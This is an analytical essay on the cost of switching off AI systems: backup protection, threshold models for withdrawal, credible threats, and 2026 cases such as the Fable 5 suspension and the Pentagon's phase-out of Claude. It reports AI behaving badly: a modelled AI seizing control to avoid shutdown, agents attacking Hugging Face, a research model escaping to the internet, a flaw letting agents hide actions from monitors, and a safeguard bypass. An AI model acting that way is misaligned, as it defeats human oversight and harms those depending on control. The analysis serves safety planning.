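Ransomware groups have an incentive to sabotage backups, similar to the one a misaligned AI might have, because victims who can restore their own data have less reason to pay. The main figures on this behaviour come from a security company, Sophos, which commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 2,974 IT and security professionals whose organisations had suffered ransomware attacks in 2023. Attackers tried to compromise the backups in 94% of cases (Security Boulevard's *Sophos* (2024)). According to FutureCIO, 57% of these attempts succeeded, so about half of all the victims had compromised backups.

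The organisations whose backups were compromised were almost twice as likely to pay the ransom, and their recovery bill was eight times higher. Losing the backups probably explains part of the difference. But organisations with badly protected backups may also have weak security in general, which would have made their recovery more expensive anyway.

More recent figures also suggest that backups reduce the pressure to pay a ransom. Among British organisations that had data encrypted in an attack, 78% used backups to recover it, up from 39% a year earlier, according to Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026). The share that paid the ransom and got data back fell from 54% to 18%. Changes this large may partly reflect differences in who answered the survey.

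The surveys support the general idea that someone who gains when recovery is difficult will attack the means of recovery, but they provide no evidence about whether an AI would have that aim. They also cover only active damage, since criminals rarely get the chance to advise a victim to cut spare capacity.

### Keeping the fallback out of the AI's reach

Developers can try to remove the incentive during training, but this may not be enough. Thornley worries that an AI trained not to block its shutdown button in particular ways may learn to avoid only those ways. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid games to be neutral about how long they run. Thorstad objects that such agents can give up useful work that a longer run would allow.

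In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer considers making shutdown an AI's main goal. Such an AI would have no obvious reason to weaken a fallback to stay on. However, Conitzer warns that people could become dependent on it before it found a way to shut itself down.

A hospital usually can't retrain its supplier's model, but it can control what the AI has access to, who tests the fallback and who decides what the fallback should be.

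The most direct protection is to keep backups that the AI cannot change or delete. They should be stored offline or with a different provider, and the AI should have no password or token for them. After the DataTalks.Club deletion, the owner added backups in more places, daily restoration tests and protection against deletion, but didn't change the agent. These measures also protect against criminals and accidents, so they may be worth paying for even if the AI is never misaligned.

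Separate copies cost money to store and are often slower to restore. If the hospital makes a disconnected copy once a week and takes 200 bookings a day, it could lose up to 1,400 bookings in a deletion. Each extra copy of patient records could also be stolen. Copies also preserve any errors in the original. If the scheduler began recording false information 60 days ago and the hospital keeps copies for 30 days, every copy it still has contains false information.

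People who don't depend on the AI should therefore test whether they can restore and use the data. They should choose which records to check and compare them with something the AI doesn't control, such as signed paper forms. If 1% of records are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong record. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance falls to 26%. The tests take staff away from other work, and even if the restored data are usable, the nurses may not be able to work without the scheduler.

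People should also write and approve the fallback plan without relying on the AI. Perez's proposed reforms include fallbacks that don't depend on AI. Existing rules give organisations little guidance. Of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements for stopping AI, and none fully specifies what must be preserved. For the hospital, the simplest arrangement is for the charge nurse who would have to carry out the plan to approve it.

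The drawback is that a plan written without the scheduler could leave out small tasks it has taken over, such as moving a scan when a porter is late, because it may have more information about the hospital's daily work than any employee does. The hospital can ask it for a list of those tasks, as long as staff check the list against records the scheduler can't edit and watch the work themselves. Using a second AI to check the list would be cheaper, but it might have the same faults as the first.

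These precautions don't stop managers from following an AI's advice to cut the fallback. The hospital could require approval for such cuts from someone who gains nothing from the savings and doesn't rely on the AI's estimate of the risk. This person would sometimes protect a supplier or team the hospital doesn't need, and the hospital would have to pay for it.

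## How the expected cost weakens a threat to withdraw

A poor fallback can weaken an organisation's bargaining position long before it switches off an AI system. For example, a hospital's AI supplier may ignore a threat to end its contract if it knows that the hospital would then face weeks of cancelled operations.

### Threats that would hurt the person making them

A threat is easy to believe when the party making it would want to carry it out anyway. Schelling (1980) gives the example of a business that threatens to cut its price if a competitor does. But a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour would lose more by striking than by giving in, so it has to find some other way to make the employer believe the threat.

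A threat like the union's can still work, because nobody has to carry it out if the other side gives way. It doesn't have to hurt the other side more than the side making it. Schelling mentions a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one. A hospital may therefore still have some bargaining power even if it would lose far more than its supplier from a withdrawal.

If the supplier ignores the threat, carrying it out would only add to the hospital's losses, and both sides would prefer an excuse not to go through with it. A supplier that foresees this has little reason to take the threat seriously. To make the threat credible, the director has to show in advance that she would be better off carrying it out.

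A vague condition makes it easier to find an excuse for not carrying out the threat. If she says she will withdraw the system when patient safety becomes unacceptable, she and the supplier will both have reasons to agree later that it is still acceptable. Schelling recommends tying a threat to something visible, even if the exact limit is arbitrary. For example, she could promise to withdraw the system if a monthly audit finds that it ranked more than 5% of patients with chest pain too low.

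### Costs before and after adapting

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye separated two costs of depending on someone else. *Sensitivity* is the cost an outside event imposes on a country before it changes its policies in response. *Vulnerability*, which they used more narrowly than in everyday speech, is the cost that remains after the country has adapted. Two countries that import the same share of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price rise, but if one can switch to its own oil at moderate cost, it is less vulnerable.

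For an organisation that withdraws an AI, sensitivity is roughly how much it loses during the degraded window, and vulnerability is the lasting loss from doing without the AI. The invented hospital drops from 200 scheduled cases a day to 120 and eventually settles at 170. It is very sensitive, because it loses 80 cases a day at first, but less vulnerable, because the lasting loss is 30 a day.

Keohane and Nye thought vulnerability mattered more for power, since a country that can adapt easily is hard to pressure for long. That makes sense over several years, but a director who has to decide this month must get through the period at 120 before she can reach 170, and a supplier can take advantage of her reluctance to go through it.

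The hospital once managed without AI, but that doesn't help her. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) compares what people had before AI with what they would have if cooperation with it broke down. Bargaining guarantees them only the second, which may be less. Suppose the hospital handled 175 cases a day before it bought the AI. Most of the booking clerks have since gone, so if it switched the system off now, it would handle 120. That is its alternative to a deal in this month's negotiation.

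### A simple model

A small model shows how the cost of the window affects the decision. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Let *p* be the probability that continuing to use the AI leads to a serious loss *H*. Withdrawing the AI avoids that loss but has a lasting cost *R* and an expected cost *W* from the degraded window. On average, withdrawal pays if *pH* is greater than *R* + *W*, so the hospital should withdraw the AI when *p* is above the threshold

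*p*\* = (*R* + *W*)/*H*.

The cost of the window includes lost output and the chance that something else goes wrong. If the hazard rate is *λ*, the window lasts for a time *T*, and a harmful event would cost *D*, then

*W* = lost output + (1 − e^(−*λT*))*D*.

Suppose that *H* is 1,000, *R* is 50, *D* is 400 and *λ* is 1% a day. Lost output starts at 10 a day and falls evenly to zero over 30 days, totalling 150. The chance of at least one harmful event in that time is about 26%, which adds 104. *W* is therefore about 254 and the threshold is about 30%. A director who thought there was a 25% chance of disaster would still do better, on average, to keep the AI running.

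If the window lasts 15 days instead of 30, *W* falls to about 131 and the threshold to 18%. With no window, the threshold would be 5%. A 30-day window accounts for about five-sixths of the total cost of withdrawing.

A hazard rate of 1% a day is high, about 18 times the ordinary rate of serious attacks assumed earlier for the hospital, although *λ* also covers accidents and failures that spread from elsewhere. If *λ* were only three times that rate, *W* would be about 169 and the threshold 22%, and nearly all of *W* would be lost output.

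The model also assumes that withdrawal removes the danger completely. If withdrawal removed only half of it, perhaps because other copies of the AI were still running, the threshold in the 30-day case would double to 61%. The model further assumes that the decision can't be postponed. A director who can wait for better evidence has one more reason to keep the AI on, though the loss may come while she waits.

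### What goes unpunished

The sum of *R* and *W* is the largest expected loss that a supplier or an AI can impose before withdrawal becomes worthwhile. In the 30-day case this is about 304. If a supplier neglects its testing and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 25%, the hospital's expected loss rises by 200, but the director is still better off carrying on. The threat of withdrawal won't deter a supplier that doesn't expect it to be carried out, however much the supplier would lose.

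A supplier can also do a lot of damage gradually. Schelling points out that if someone can retaliate only with one large act, the other side can proceed in small steps, none large enough to provoke it. A supplier that cut all its testing at once might lose the contract, but if it cut a little each quarter, the director might never have an obvious moment to act.

A high threshold also means that the director will tend to keep using the AI when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI will lead to disaster. With no window, she would withdraw it on that estimate alone. With the 15-day window, she needs evidence that is about twice as likely to appear if the AI is heading for disaster as if it isn't, and with the 30-day window, about four times as likely. A few odd rankings on a busy day will seldom be such strong evidence.

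A customer who expects leaving to be costly may stop looking for evidence she would not act on. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI supplier and a customer who can monitor the product after adopting it. Monitoring costs money, and it helps her only if she can respond to what she finds, by leaving or obtaining compensation. High switching costs weaken her response, so she monitors less. The supplier expects this and does less to prevent harm, while still producing the documents it needs to make a sale.

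In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the supplier does nothing to prevent it, 37% when switching is very costly, and 27% when switching is much cheaper. These results depend on numbers chosen for illustration, and nobody has tested the model against real suppliers. But the example shows how a product can be worse because a threat to withdraw isn't credible, even if nobody states the threat.

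### Why the threshold rises with integration

The more an organisation builds its work around an AI, the harder it is to stop using that AI. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how companies adapt their development processes, tests, tools and staff skills to one AI model or platform, which makes switching to another technically difficult and expensive. The hospital would face the same problem if it rewrote its procedures around the scheduler's particular way of booking.

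The table applies the model to increasingly dependent hospitals. It keeps the lasting cost at 50, although deeper integration would probably raise that too.

| Window | Lost output | Expected cost of other harm | *W* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 15 days, starting at 10 a day | 75 | 56 | 131 | 18% |
| 30 days, starting at 10 a day | 150 | 104 | 254 | 30% |
| 30 days, starting at 20 a day | 300 | 104 | 404 | 45% |
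| 60 days, starting at 20 a day | 600 | 180 | 780 | 83% |
| 90 days, starting at 20 a day | 900 | 237 | 1,137 | Above 100% |

In the last row, withdrawal costs more than the loss it would prevent. The hospital should keep the AI even if the loss is certain, so a threat to withdraw has no force.

If the threshold is rising, a director may have reason to act early. Mohseni draws on research about conflicts in which a party losing power may prefer to act while it still can, because its stronger opponent can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms. Suppose the hospital's threshold is 18% this year and will be 30% next year, and the director puts the risk at 20%. She should withdraw the AI now, because if her estimate stays the same, she won't find it worthwhile next year.

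However, in four out of five such cases the AI would not have led to disaster. An organisation that follows this reasoning will give up many harmless AI systems. It may do better to keep the AI and stop the threshold from rising, if that takes few resources.

### When the loss would be permanent

The most serious objection is that a month or two of disruption is trivial next to a permanent loss of control over AI. If *H* is 100,000 instead of 1,000 and nothing else changes, the threshold in the 30-day case falls from 30% to 0.3%. The window still raises the threshold sixfold, from 0.05% to 0.3%, but anyone who takes the danger seriously would probably estimate its probability as higher than either figure.

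That is a good reason for people to accept a painful withdrawal when they think the danger is that great, but it is less helpful for predicting what they will do. The director and her patients would suffer nearly all the harm from the window, while a global catastrophe would harm everyone. If she counts only a hundredth of the catastrophe's harm, her *H* falls back to 1,000 and her threshold rises back to 30%. Small probabilities are also very difficult to estimate. Two careful people could look at the same AI and put the danger at 0.1% and 1%, on opposite sides of the lower threshold.

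The cost of the window may also grow with the scale of the danger. An AI that could cause a national disaster is probably one that a nation relies on. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the obligation of states to regulate AI, warns that it may be impossible to shut down AI built into power grids, communications and finance without disrupting civilisation. If *H*, *R*, *D* and the lost output are all a hundred times larger, the threshold is 30% again.

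The objection is therefore strongest where the possible loss is much larger than any harm that could occur during the window. This would be true of an extremely capable AI that few services depend on yet, such as one a laboratory is still testing. It is much less clearly true of an AI that already runs essential services.

### Partial withdrawal

The director can switch the AI off in some places and keep it in others. In Schelling's example of foreign aid, ending all aid may be so painful for both countries that the recipient doesn't believe the threat. A threat to make a small cut after each small misuse is easier to believe, and if the recipient still has doubts, a few cuts may remove them without much damage.

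Suppose the hospital has ten departments and withdraws the AI from one of them, at a tenth of the total cost, or about 30. This is no more cost-effective as protection than a full withdrawal, because it removes only about a tenth of the danger. But it can be a much more cost-effective way to put pressure on the supplier. If repairing the neglected system is worth 200 to the hospital, a withdrawal costing 30 is worthwhile on average if it has at least a 15% chance of persuading the supplier to make the repair. A full withdrawal costing 304 would not be worthwhile for the repair alone, even if it were certain to succeed.

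The hospital can also increase the pressure over time. Schelling notes that landlords find it easier to remove tenants by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force. The hospital could similarly withdraw the AI from one more department every fortnight until the supplier acts. The early steps are credible because they do the hospital little harm, and the supplier can stop the withdrawals at any point by acting.

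This works only if both sides can see what the hospital has done. In 1950, the American agency running Marshall Plan aid announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to others. But it hadn't fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. Schelling thought the plan was implausible for this reason. A hospital that threatens to use an AI less should therefore say how much it uses the AI now.

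Some AI systems are also hard to divide. The triage system can stop in one department and continue in another, but a scheduler that covers only nine departments out of ten may double-book the scanners they all share. Partial withdrawal is least suitable when the danger is urgent, because it leaves most of the AI running and warns whoever controls the AI. Withdrawing the AI from one department does let the hospital find out how long the period of vulnerability lasts, with less disruption than a full withdrawal. If that department recovers in a week, the threat to withdraw the AI everywhere becomes more credible, but a bad month would make the threat weaker than before.

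### Reputation and binding commitments

An organisation may reasonably carry out a threat that costs more than it saves if others are watching. Suppose the danger is 25%. A full withdrawal costs the hospital 304 and avoids an expected loss of 250, a net loss of 54. But the withdrawal may still be worth it if the hospital has nine other suppliers and each becomes more careful as a result. If each supplier's improvement is worth 10 to the hospital, the total gain is 90, which exceeds the loss.

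Schelling says that a reputation can support a threat only if similar issues will come up again. A hospital that renews dozens of contracts can therefore make better use of its reputation than one that buys a single system for fifteen years. But a hospital that gives in also gets a reputation for giving in. If the supplier expects the director to be pressured into restarting the system within a week, even a real withdrawal may not worry it much.

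The director can also give up some of her freedom to change her mind. Schelling suggests making a contract with a third party or handing the matter to an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who isn't responsible for the resulting losses. The hospital might require an independent safety officer to stop the AI after a failed audit. The director and the supplier should not be able to cancel this arrangement between themselves, since both will want to if the threat fails.

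Sienicki and Sienicki propose, as safety measures, automatic limits and precautionary shutdowns that act on warning signs before anyone fully understands the problem. These would also make a threat more credible by leaving people less to decide, but they will sometimes react to a false alarm. If a rule stops the AI whenever the danger reaches 15%, the hospital will lose 304 to avoid an expected loss of 150. That may be worth accepting to deter misbehaviour, but people suffering through an unnecessary shutdown will want to change the rule.

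### Whether a threat can deter an AI

The threats discussed so far have mainly been aimed at suppliers. A threat to switch off an AI can influence the AI's own behaviour only if the AI in some way favours staying on, can learn about the threat, and can connect it with what it does. Schelling notes that people who can't understand a threat, or are too obstinate to respond to one, may discourage others from threatening them. An AI that is indifferent to being switched off may discourage such threats in much the same way.

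Nobody knows how many AI systems would be indifferent. Thorstad argues that existing arguments for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence. If he is right, threats may have no effect on many systems, but those systems should also be easier to switch off. Withdrawal can still protect people from an AI that the threat can't deter, and the same threshold applies to that decision.

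An AI is more worrying if a threat can deter it, because its preference for staying on also gives it a reason to interfere with the shutdown. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that receives one unit of reward for every step it keeps running. At each step, there is a fixed probability that people will permanently shut it down. The AI can accept a one-off penalty to seize control and remove that risk.

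If the AI values each step's reward at 99% of the one before, and the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, it will give up to about 49 units of reward to seize control. If the chance of shutdown is 0.1%, it will give up only about 8. Making a shutdown more likely can therefore give a misaligned AI a stronger reason to seize control. The model exaggerates the danger by assuming that an attempt always succeeds. It also assumes that the AI cares only about its own reward.

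The AI in Saklakov's model faces the same chance of shutdown however well it behaves, so people aren't threatening it in Schelling's sense. Deterrence depends on the difference between the consequences of bad and good behaviour. If an AI that cooperates has no chance of being shut down, then under the formula it has no reason to seize control, even if it would lose nothing by doing so. A threat to withdraw should therefore come with a believable assurance that the AI will keep running if it behaves well.

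This makes it less obvious that a low threshold always helps deterrence. A hospital with no degraded window would switch off an AI if it saw a 5% chance that the AI was misbehaving, and most of the systems it stopped would have done nothing wrong. Such a hospital can easily carry out its threats, but it can't give much assurance that it will leave a well-behaved system running. Better evidence about which systems are misbehaving would help with both the threats and the assurance.

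An AI might also become so capable that withdrawal no longer hurts it much. In Mohseni's model, people can keep an uncaring AI cooperative only if it depends on what they supply or if they can inflict large enough losses on it. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of all resources to live as well as they did before. If the AI needs nothing from them, people can do better than before only if a breakdown in cooperation would make it lose more than a quarter of what it could produce with all the resources. A fixed loss is a smaller share of what a more capable AI could produce, so the threat weakens as the AI becomes more capable. Mohseni assumes, rather than shows, that AI will come to need people less. An AI whose aims include human welfare could treat people well without any threat.

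### When the other side misjudges the cost

The effect of a threat depends on what the other side believes about *W*, and that belief may be wrong. Suppose the hospital has quietly trained its staff and cut the window to 15 days, so its threshold is 18%. The AI, relying on old information, still believes the window is 30 days and the threshold is 30%. If the AI raises the danger to 25%, expecting to be left on, the hospital will switch it off. The hospital has protected itself but failed to deter the AI, and both are worse off than if the AI had known about the training.

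If an AI or supplier instead underestimates the cost of the window, it may take a bluff seriously, which could help the hospital. But a scheduler that books every bed and tracks every shift may predict better than the director how the hospital would cope without it. The director may also overestimate the cost because she has never tested the fallback, and then she will put up with more than she needs to.

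A hospital that wants its preparation to deter misbehaviour has to reveal some of it, for instance by announcing rehearsal results. But the same information can help attackers. Ukraine, for example, tries to hide how quickly its energy system recovers. A sensible compromise is to reveal how fast the service came back but not how staff restored it, although a supplier may then suspect the hospital of exaggerating.

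### Suppliers

A supplier is easier to threaten than an AI, because it clearly responds to money and a court can enforce a contract against it. The hospital may also be able to switch to another supplier, which lowers the lasting cost and might shorten the period of vulnerability.

How easily the hypothetical hospital can switch providers depends on what it bought. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that a firm that builds its own software on top of an AI model can switch fairly easily, because several providers offer comparable models and the firm keeps its code. Switching is harder for a firm that buys finished software with AI built in, because the software uses proprietary data formats and is connected to the firm's other systems. The hospital bought its scheduler as a finished product, so it is in a weaker position to threaten to leave.

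AI itself might make switching cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that AI agents could handle most of the work of moving to a new system, such as matching data fields and testing connections. The main remaining obstacles would be data that customers can't export and partners who refuse to move with them. This is a forecast, and the savings would help only organisations that are replacing one AI with another. A hospital that has lost confidence in AI altogether would have to do the work by hand.

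A single hospital may also be too small for its supplier to care about. If fifty hospitals threaten to leave together, the supplier has far more to lose, but the threat is also harder to carry out because the hospitals couldn't take each other's patients. They could reduce this problem by agreeing to leave one at a time, which would also divide the threat into small steps.

A hospital that can't credibly threaten to leave its supplier can still put pressure on it through independent audits and liability, neither of which requires the hospital to get through a period of degraded operation. In Burnat and Davidson's model, strong enough audits lead the supplier to prevent harm however costly it is to switch. Liability for actual harm also gives the supplier a reason to be careful, even if the customer never looks for problems.

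### Foreign states

A country that relies on foreign AI might threaten to ban it if the supplier's government uses it for spying. That government may care more about intelligence and influence than about its companies' revenue, so the loss of sales might not deter it. It can also cut off the AI first, at a time that suits it.

A hostile state can also make the window more dangerous, which an ordinary supplier cannot lawfully do. It may already have access to the country's networks and could attack while services are degraded. If this doubles the hazard rate in the 30-day example to 2% a day, *W* rises from 254 to about 330 and the threshold rises from 30% to 38%. The state may not need to attack if the country's leaders expect it to.

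*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out what deterrence requires when states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. The threatening state needs clear red lines that it can monitor, as well as the ability and the will to act, and the target must respond to costs as expected. Spying through an AI product is hard to observe and easy to deny, so it would be difficult to draw a red line around it. A country that threatens a ban can usually impose one, but its will to do so is in doubt. Sabotage may be more credible in this respect, because the country would damage someone else's AI while keeping its own. But sabotage risks retaliation, which could still cause a degraded window at home.

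States usually have more time than a hospital director to reduce their dependence. The Strategist's *Power and interdependence in the Trump era* argues that countries which can't leave American economic networks in the short term will have stronger reasons to leave in the long run if the United States keeps using those networks against them. Similarly, a government that exploits another country's dependence on AI could give that country a reason to build its own systems, train its staff and find other suppliers. A threat to withdraw that nobody would believe this year could then become credible within a decade.

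## What decision-makers did when AI had to be withdrawn

If people fear the vulnerable period after an AI is switched off, we would expect them to hesitate when asked to switch one off. In 2026, the US government, the Pentagon and two AI developers all had to decide whether to stop using, supplying or training an AI. Their choices are the most direct evidence available of whether people hesitate, although in every case people still had other AI to use.

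### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

Two days later, Amazon told US officials that it had found a way round the safeguards. Officials first spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which relays a Politico report. But an Anthropic source said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models, which Anthropic left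 running.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a second model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Fortune (2026) noted that the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

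Anthropic refused a request but obeyed an order within five hours. It said it had refused because the danger was small, though fear of the cost could also explain the refusal. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with its contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking believed that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

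If Anthropic was right about the danger, it had a reason to refuse even if a withdrawal would have done it no harm. In its statement, Anthropic also objected to recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, so the disruption probably influenced its decision.

OpenAI responded differently later in June, when the government asked it to delay GPT-5.6, which it had not yet released. Perez reports that OpenAI complied under protest, although the government was relying only on voluntary agreements. A developer may find it easier to hold back a model than to withdraw one that people are already using, but OpenAI had also just seen what happened to a company that refused.

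The government let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got access first. Officials may have worried about what cyber-defenders had lost, or they may just have trusted this group more than the public. They approved the group's access on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, almost 19 days after it went offline.

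The restored model was slightly less useful to programmers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon found and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

### What customers and cyber-defenders lost

Most businesses probably lost little, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. In *Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester judged that most companies had not yet meaningfully built the new models into their products. It warned that the next suspension might come later in a model's life, when customers depend on it more, and that a supplier might be legally barred from giving them notice.

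Cyber-defenders were more upset. Within two days, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google had asked the government to reverse its decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Their letter said the order had taken the best models away from defenders. It had nearly 150 signatories by the time of Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

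Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences before attackers learned to make full use of such models. She also thought a blunt restriction could push people towards less visible workarounds. Perez notes that about fifty organisations had been in Anthropic's programme since early April. Some defenders had therefore had more time than the public to come to rely on this type of model.

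These complaints were about lost opportunities and a bad precedent. Nobody in these reports described an attack that succeeded because the model was unavailable, and the signatories had an interest in getting it back.

The suspension therefore shows only how officials acted when users did not yet depend heavily on the model. Under the threshold model, the expected loss during the window was close to zero for most users. Most of the loss also fell on Anthropic and its customers rather than on the officials who ordered the suspension. The officials' willingness to stop a three-day-old model is weak evidence of how they would treat one that hospitals had used for three years.

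### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI chose to pause some of its work in August and September. The first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning training on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that when OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller runs continued.

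Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products also continued. OpenAI said its new safeguards had come at great cost. Experts estimated the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million, but nobody outside the company knows what the delay cost.

The second pause lasted 11 days. It began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

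This pause went further than the August one, because OpenAI also stopped running its most capable models internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that this internal use resumed along with training. Researchers who relied on those models would also have had a period of reduced capacity, though it is unclear how much their work slowed. OpenAI still used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its test environments. They found several, and OpenAI made repairs before it restarted.

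That is better than restarting a system unchanged, but OpenAI was judging its own repairs. In a separate review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, had found weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times reports that neither group had verified the fixes.

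The pauses are good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up time and money for safety without a legal order, but much weaker evidence that it would withdraw a product. A hospital using one of OpenAI's existing models could carry on as before, so the company did not face thousands of customers who had suddenly lost a service.

### The Pentagon's six months

The Pentagon had more to lose by switching off an AI, because it already used Anthropic's Claude models in military operations. It wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

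Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract or declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic did not give way, and on 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that he was applying the label.

President Donald Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately, but PBS reported that he gave the Pentagon six months to phase out technology already embedded in military platforms. Both instructions concerned the same supplier and came on the same date, but the organisation that depended more on the AI got more time. This is the clearest sign among the 2026 cases that dependence delays a withdrawal. However, the Pentagon differed from the other agencies in other ways, and it was about to go to war with Iran.

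According to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which helps the military identify targets, and US forces reportedly used it during strikes on Iran. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that removing Claude was not like deleting Outlook from a desktop. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted to avoid depriving troops of important tools during major combat. The two sides discussed a smooth transition while preparing for court.

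The Pentagon kept using a product in wartime after officially labeling it a risk to national security. Officials may have thought that an abrupt stop would be more dangerous than the product. Or they may have used the label mainly to punish Anthropic, as the company argued in court. In that case they never saw an urgent danger, and the six-month period is weaker evidence that they tolerated one because stopping would be disruptive.

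A long handover can make a withdrawal worthwhile when a sudden stop is not. The hospital in the earlier invented example expected to lose 250 by keeping its AI and 304 by stopping it at once. Suppose the danger is spread evenly over a year and a six-month handover avoids the degraded window completely. The hospital then expects to lose 175, made up of half the danger (125) and the lasting loss of 50. This reasoning suits a contract dispute better than an emergency, because a disaster that is likely within weeks will probably happen before the handover ends.

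Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that some military users were delaying the switch, while others were preparing to return to Claude after the dispute. They thought the alternatives were worse. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explained that replacing a model takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

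METR reported in 2026 that software developers were similarly reluctant to do tasks without AI. A director who orders a withdrawal needs such people to cooperate, although not wanting to give up a convenient tool is different from leaving a dangerous one running.

On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The six months had already run out by then. However, the Maven work, one of the most critical uses, had moved months earlier.

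Michael said the transition had been great and Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. He was defending his own department's decision and gave no measurements. He also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. In March, according to KIOS, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin said it expected minimal disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier.

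Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic on 25 September. The department has since stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson said in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. But a judge in California sided with Anthropic over the broader federal restrictions on 27 August, and that ruling still stands. Some federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 in June, less than four months after Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI.

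### When nobody stops the system

All these decision-makers had the power to stop something, but people did not always have that power in the incidents of AI harm that Perez studied. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified the 1,213 incidents under rules that Perez had fixed in advance. They found no stop in about 80% of them.

When nobody stopped a system that could have been stopped, people lacked either the legal authority or the technical means. They mostly lacked the authority when the harm was economic, societal or related to information, and the technical means when the harm was physical or involved AI agents. A hospital director, for example, usually has the authority to switch off her hospital's scheduler, so she is more likely to lack a way to stop all the actions it has already started.

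Using two models from different laboratories guards against the quirks of either one, but both may still make the same mistakes, particularly when an incident report is short. Incident reports also seldom record what a manager was thinking. If she had the authority and means to stop a system but feared the disruption, the database might not record that fear. The 80% figure is therefore poor evidence of whether managers hesitated because of the disruption.

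People can also fail to stop a machine when they have the authority and the means to do so and stopping it would have almost no downside. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and for more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually pressed it, but the man died ten days later. Confusion, or the expectation that somebody else will act, may also explain some cases in which people leave an AI running.

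### A prediction from 2023

Three years before these events, O'Brien, Ee and Williams warned in *Deployment corrections* (2023) that developers might find it hard to restrict a released model because users would come to depend on it. They also expected developers to worry about their reputation, lost revenue and lawsuits. A company that pulled a model as a precaution might fall behind less cautious competitors.

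| Case in 2026 | What stopped | What people could still use | Timing | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
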